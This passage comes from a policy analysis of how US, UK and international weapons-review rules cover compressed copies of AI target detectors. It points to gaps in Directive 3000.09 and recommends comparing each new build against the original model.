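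Congress may add its own requirements. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill with provisions on autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that these provisions largely follow language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Bill text from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. Monitoring could reveal that a compressed model performs worse than expected, but only after soldiers have begun to rely on it.

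### Software tests and guidance on AI

A separate manual, the Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024), governs operational tests of software, including software embedded in weapons. Its general policy requires testing that supports "each incremental capability" and keeps pace with software releases, but it doesn't mention compression.

The manual also lists regression tests among the developer's tasks. These check that a new build hasn't broken something that used to work, which is the risk with a compressed copy. They are therefore relevant when an engineer compiles the same detector for a cheaper chip, even though this adds no capability and the wording above may seem not to apply. The manual also says that test environments should represent operational conditions. Running the regression tests on the FP32 network in a data center would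 not serve the purpose of either provision.

Both Pentagon documents make the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for issuing guidance on how to test AI. That guidance would be the best place for detailed rules on compressed models, since it is easier to revise than a directive.

Britain's counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (version 1.1, November 2024). It sets a standard of "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website. This standard concerns the people who supervise a system and doesn't directly address number formats. But a supervisor can't judge detections properly if compression has made their confidence scores misleading.

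### Legal review of weapons

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention software or compression, and it doesn't say when a modified weapon counts as new.

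The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its policy is clearer on this point. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Even modifications too small to require a new senior review need a legal review, although the directive doesn't specify whether recompiling a model counts as a modification.

A reviewer can't determine from a network's design whether it will tell soldiers from civilians, so the review depends on test results. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, argues that testers should ask whether they can prove that a specific system does its task lawfully in a specific context. Callahan works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest because it develops such tests, but the argument is sound.

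One of Callahan's examples is a convoy of pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. Testers would have to try the system on thousands of ambiguous scenes like this. These are also the scenes where rounding changes the model's answers most often, so if the reviewer sees only the original model's results, the evidence is least reliable in the cases that matter most legally.

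Callahan also calls a single check before deployment "dangerously insufficient" because enemies and conditions change. A new compressed copy is another reason to repeat the check, even if nothing on the battlefield has changed.

### Does general wording cover the copy?

| Text | Does it mention compression? | What could trigger new tests |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Yes, as conversion, optimization and choice of arithmetic | Any change to the model after training, or a new chip |
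| Directive 3000.09 | No, but "any further changes" implies it | A change after initial operational testing |
| US manual on software tests | Not in its general policy, but regression tests imply it | A new capability or build |
| Article 36 | No | A weapon that the state considers new |

There are good reasons to keep the military wording general. A directive that listed INT8, pruning and distillation would soon be out of date, and a company could avoid it by using an unlisted method. The phrase "any further changes" covers those methods too. Operational tests also include the compressed copy even if no one mentions it, and testers will see on the first flight if the detector finds nothing.

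Flight tests are much worse at revealing smaller losses in accuracy because they include too few encounters with targets. Testers need a large set of stored images to detect these losses, but the directive doesn't say whether the original model or the compressed copy must be tested on them. A supplier could therefore submit flight results from the compressed copy with accuracy figures from the original without breaking any explicit rule.

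Those accuracy figures could be badly misleading. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) reports that the best detectors for edge devices perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Much of that gap may come from smaller networks rather than from rounding, so it doesn't measure compression alone. Still, it shows that a laboratory score may be a poor guide to performance on the drone.

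The American rule leaves another gap because its clause on changes applies only after initial operational testing, and engineers usually compress a model before that. Until then, only the general duty to test the system applies, and someone has to notice that the accuracy figures came from an earlier version of the model. The engineer who compiles the model may regard that step as packaging, but the aerial detector *AeroEdge* lost most of its accuracy during compilation, before any rounding to 8 bits.

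The Pentagon's general wording therefore covers the compressed copy but doesn't ensure that anyone measures how it differs from the original. EASA's phrase "any post-training model transformation" is just as general, but it applies from the end of training and comes with a requirement to set a tolerance in advance. A similar sentence in the next version of Directive 3000.09 would close most of the gap and would be a better remedy than more technical detail.

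### Speed and the capacity to test

A better rule would still need staff to apply it, and Steckler reports that a Pentagon memorandum of May 2025 cut its office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by nearly 74 percent in staff and 80 percent in budget. Under Directive 3000.09, the director decides when to order tests of new operating states and of the whole weapon after a change. The military services have their own duty to test changes, but they now do so with less outside supervision.

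Meanwhile, the pressure to field AI quickly has grown. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up its adoption across the military, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports. The Pentagon is also creating a command for autonomous warfare, which is supposed to begin operating by October 1, 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes near-term milestones that include career fields for robotics, talks with Congress about new authorities, and the choice of a commander, but none that concern testing.

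Ukraine provides the best argument for testing and approving systems quickly. Before 2022, the process took one to two years for an uncrewed system, and now it can take as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." In a country under attack, more people can die waiting for a better-tested drone than from using a flawed one.

Steckler accepts this reasoning for cheap drones that people fly, but not for fully autonomous ones, whose failures can do more harm. The reasoning also holds only if soldiers notice the failure. They would soon abandon a drone that crashed on every flight, but would have much more trouble noticing that a new copy of the detector misses one more vehicle in twenty, particularly if the drone attacks without a radio link and doesn't come back.

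Both slow and hasty testing have caused problems for the US military. The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, first flew in 2013, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019. Switchblade drones reached soldiers relatively quickly, but their initial testing was too limited to prepare them for the jamming in Ukraine, where they performed poorly. Software updates can also break a working weapon, even when its hardware is mature. The THAAD missile defense system had been in service for more than a decade when it failed tests after software upgrades, some as late as 2020.

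Testing takes about 15 percent of the cost of developing a guided weapon, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites, so cutting it is tempting. Comparing a compressed detector with its original on stored pictures is one of the cheapest tests, since it takes minutes once the pictures are labeled. Steckler recommends modernizing the Pentagon's tests instead of eliminating them, and investing more in test environments and in teams that try to make systems fail. Automatically comparing every new build with the original would fit that approach and leave the remaining testers more time for flights.
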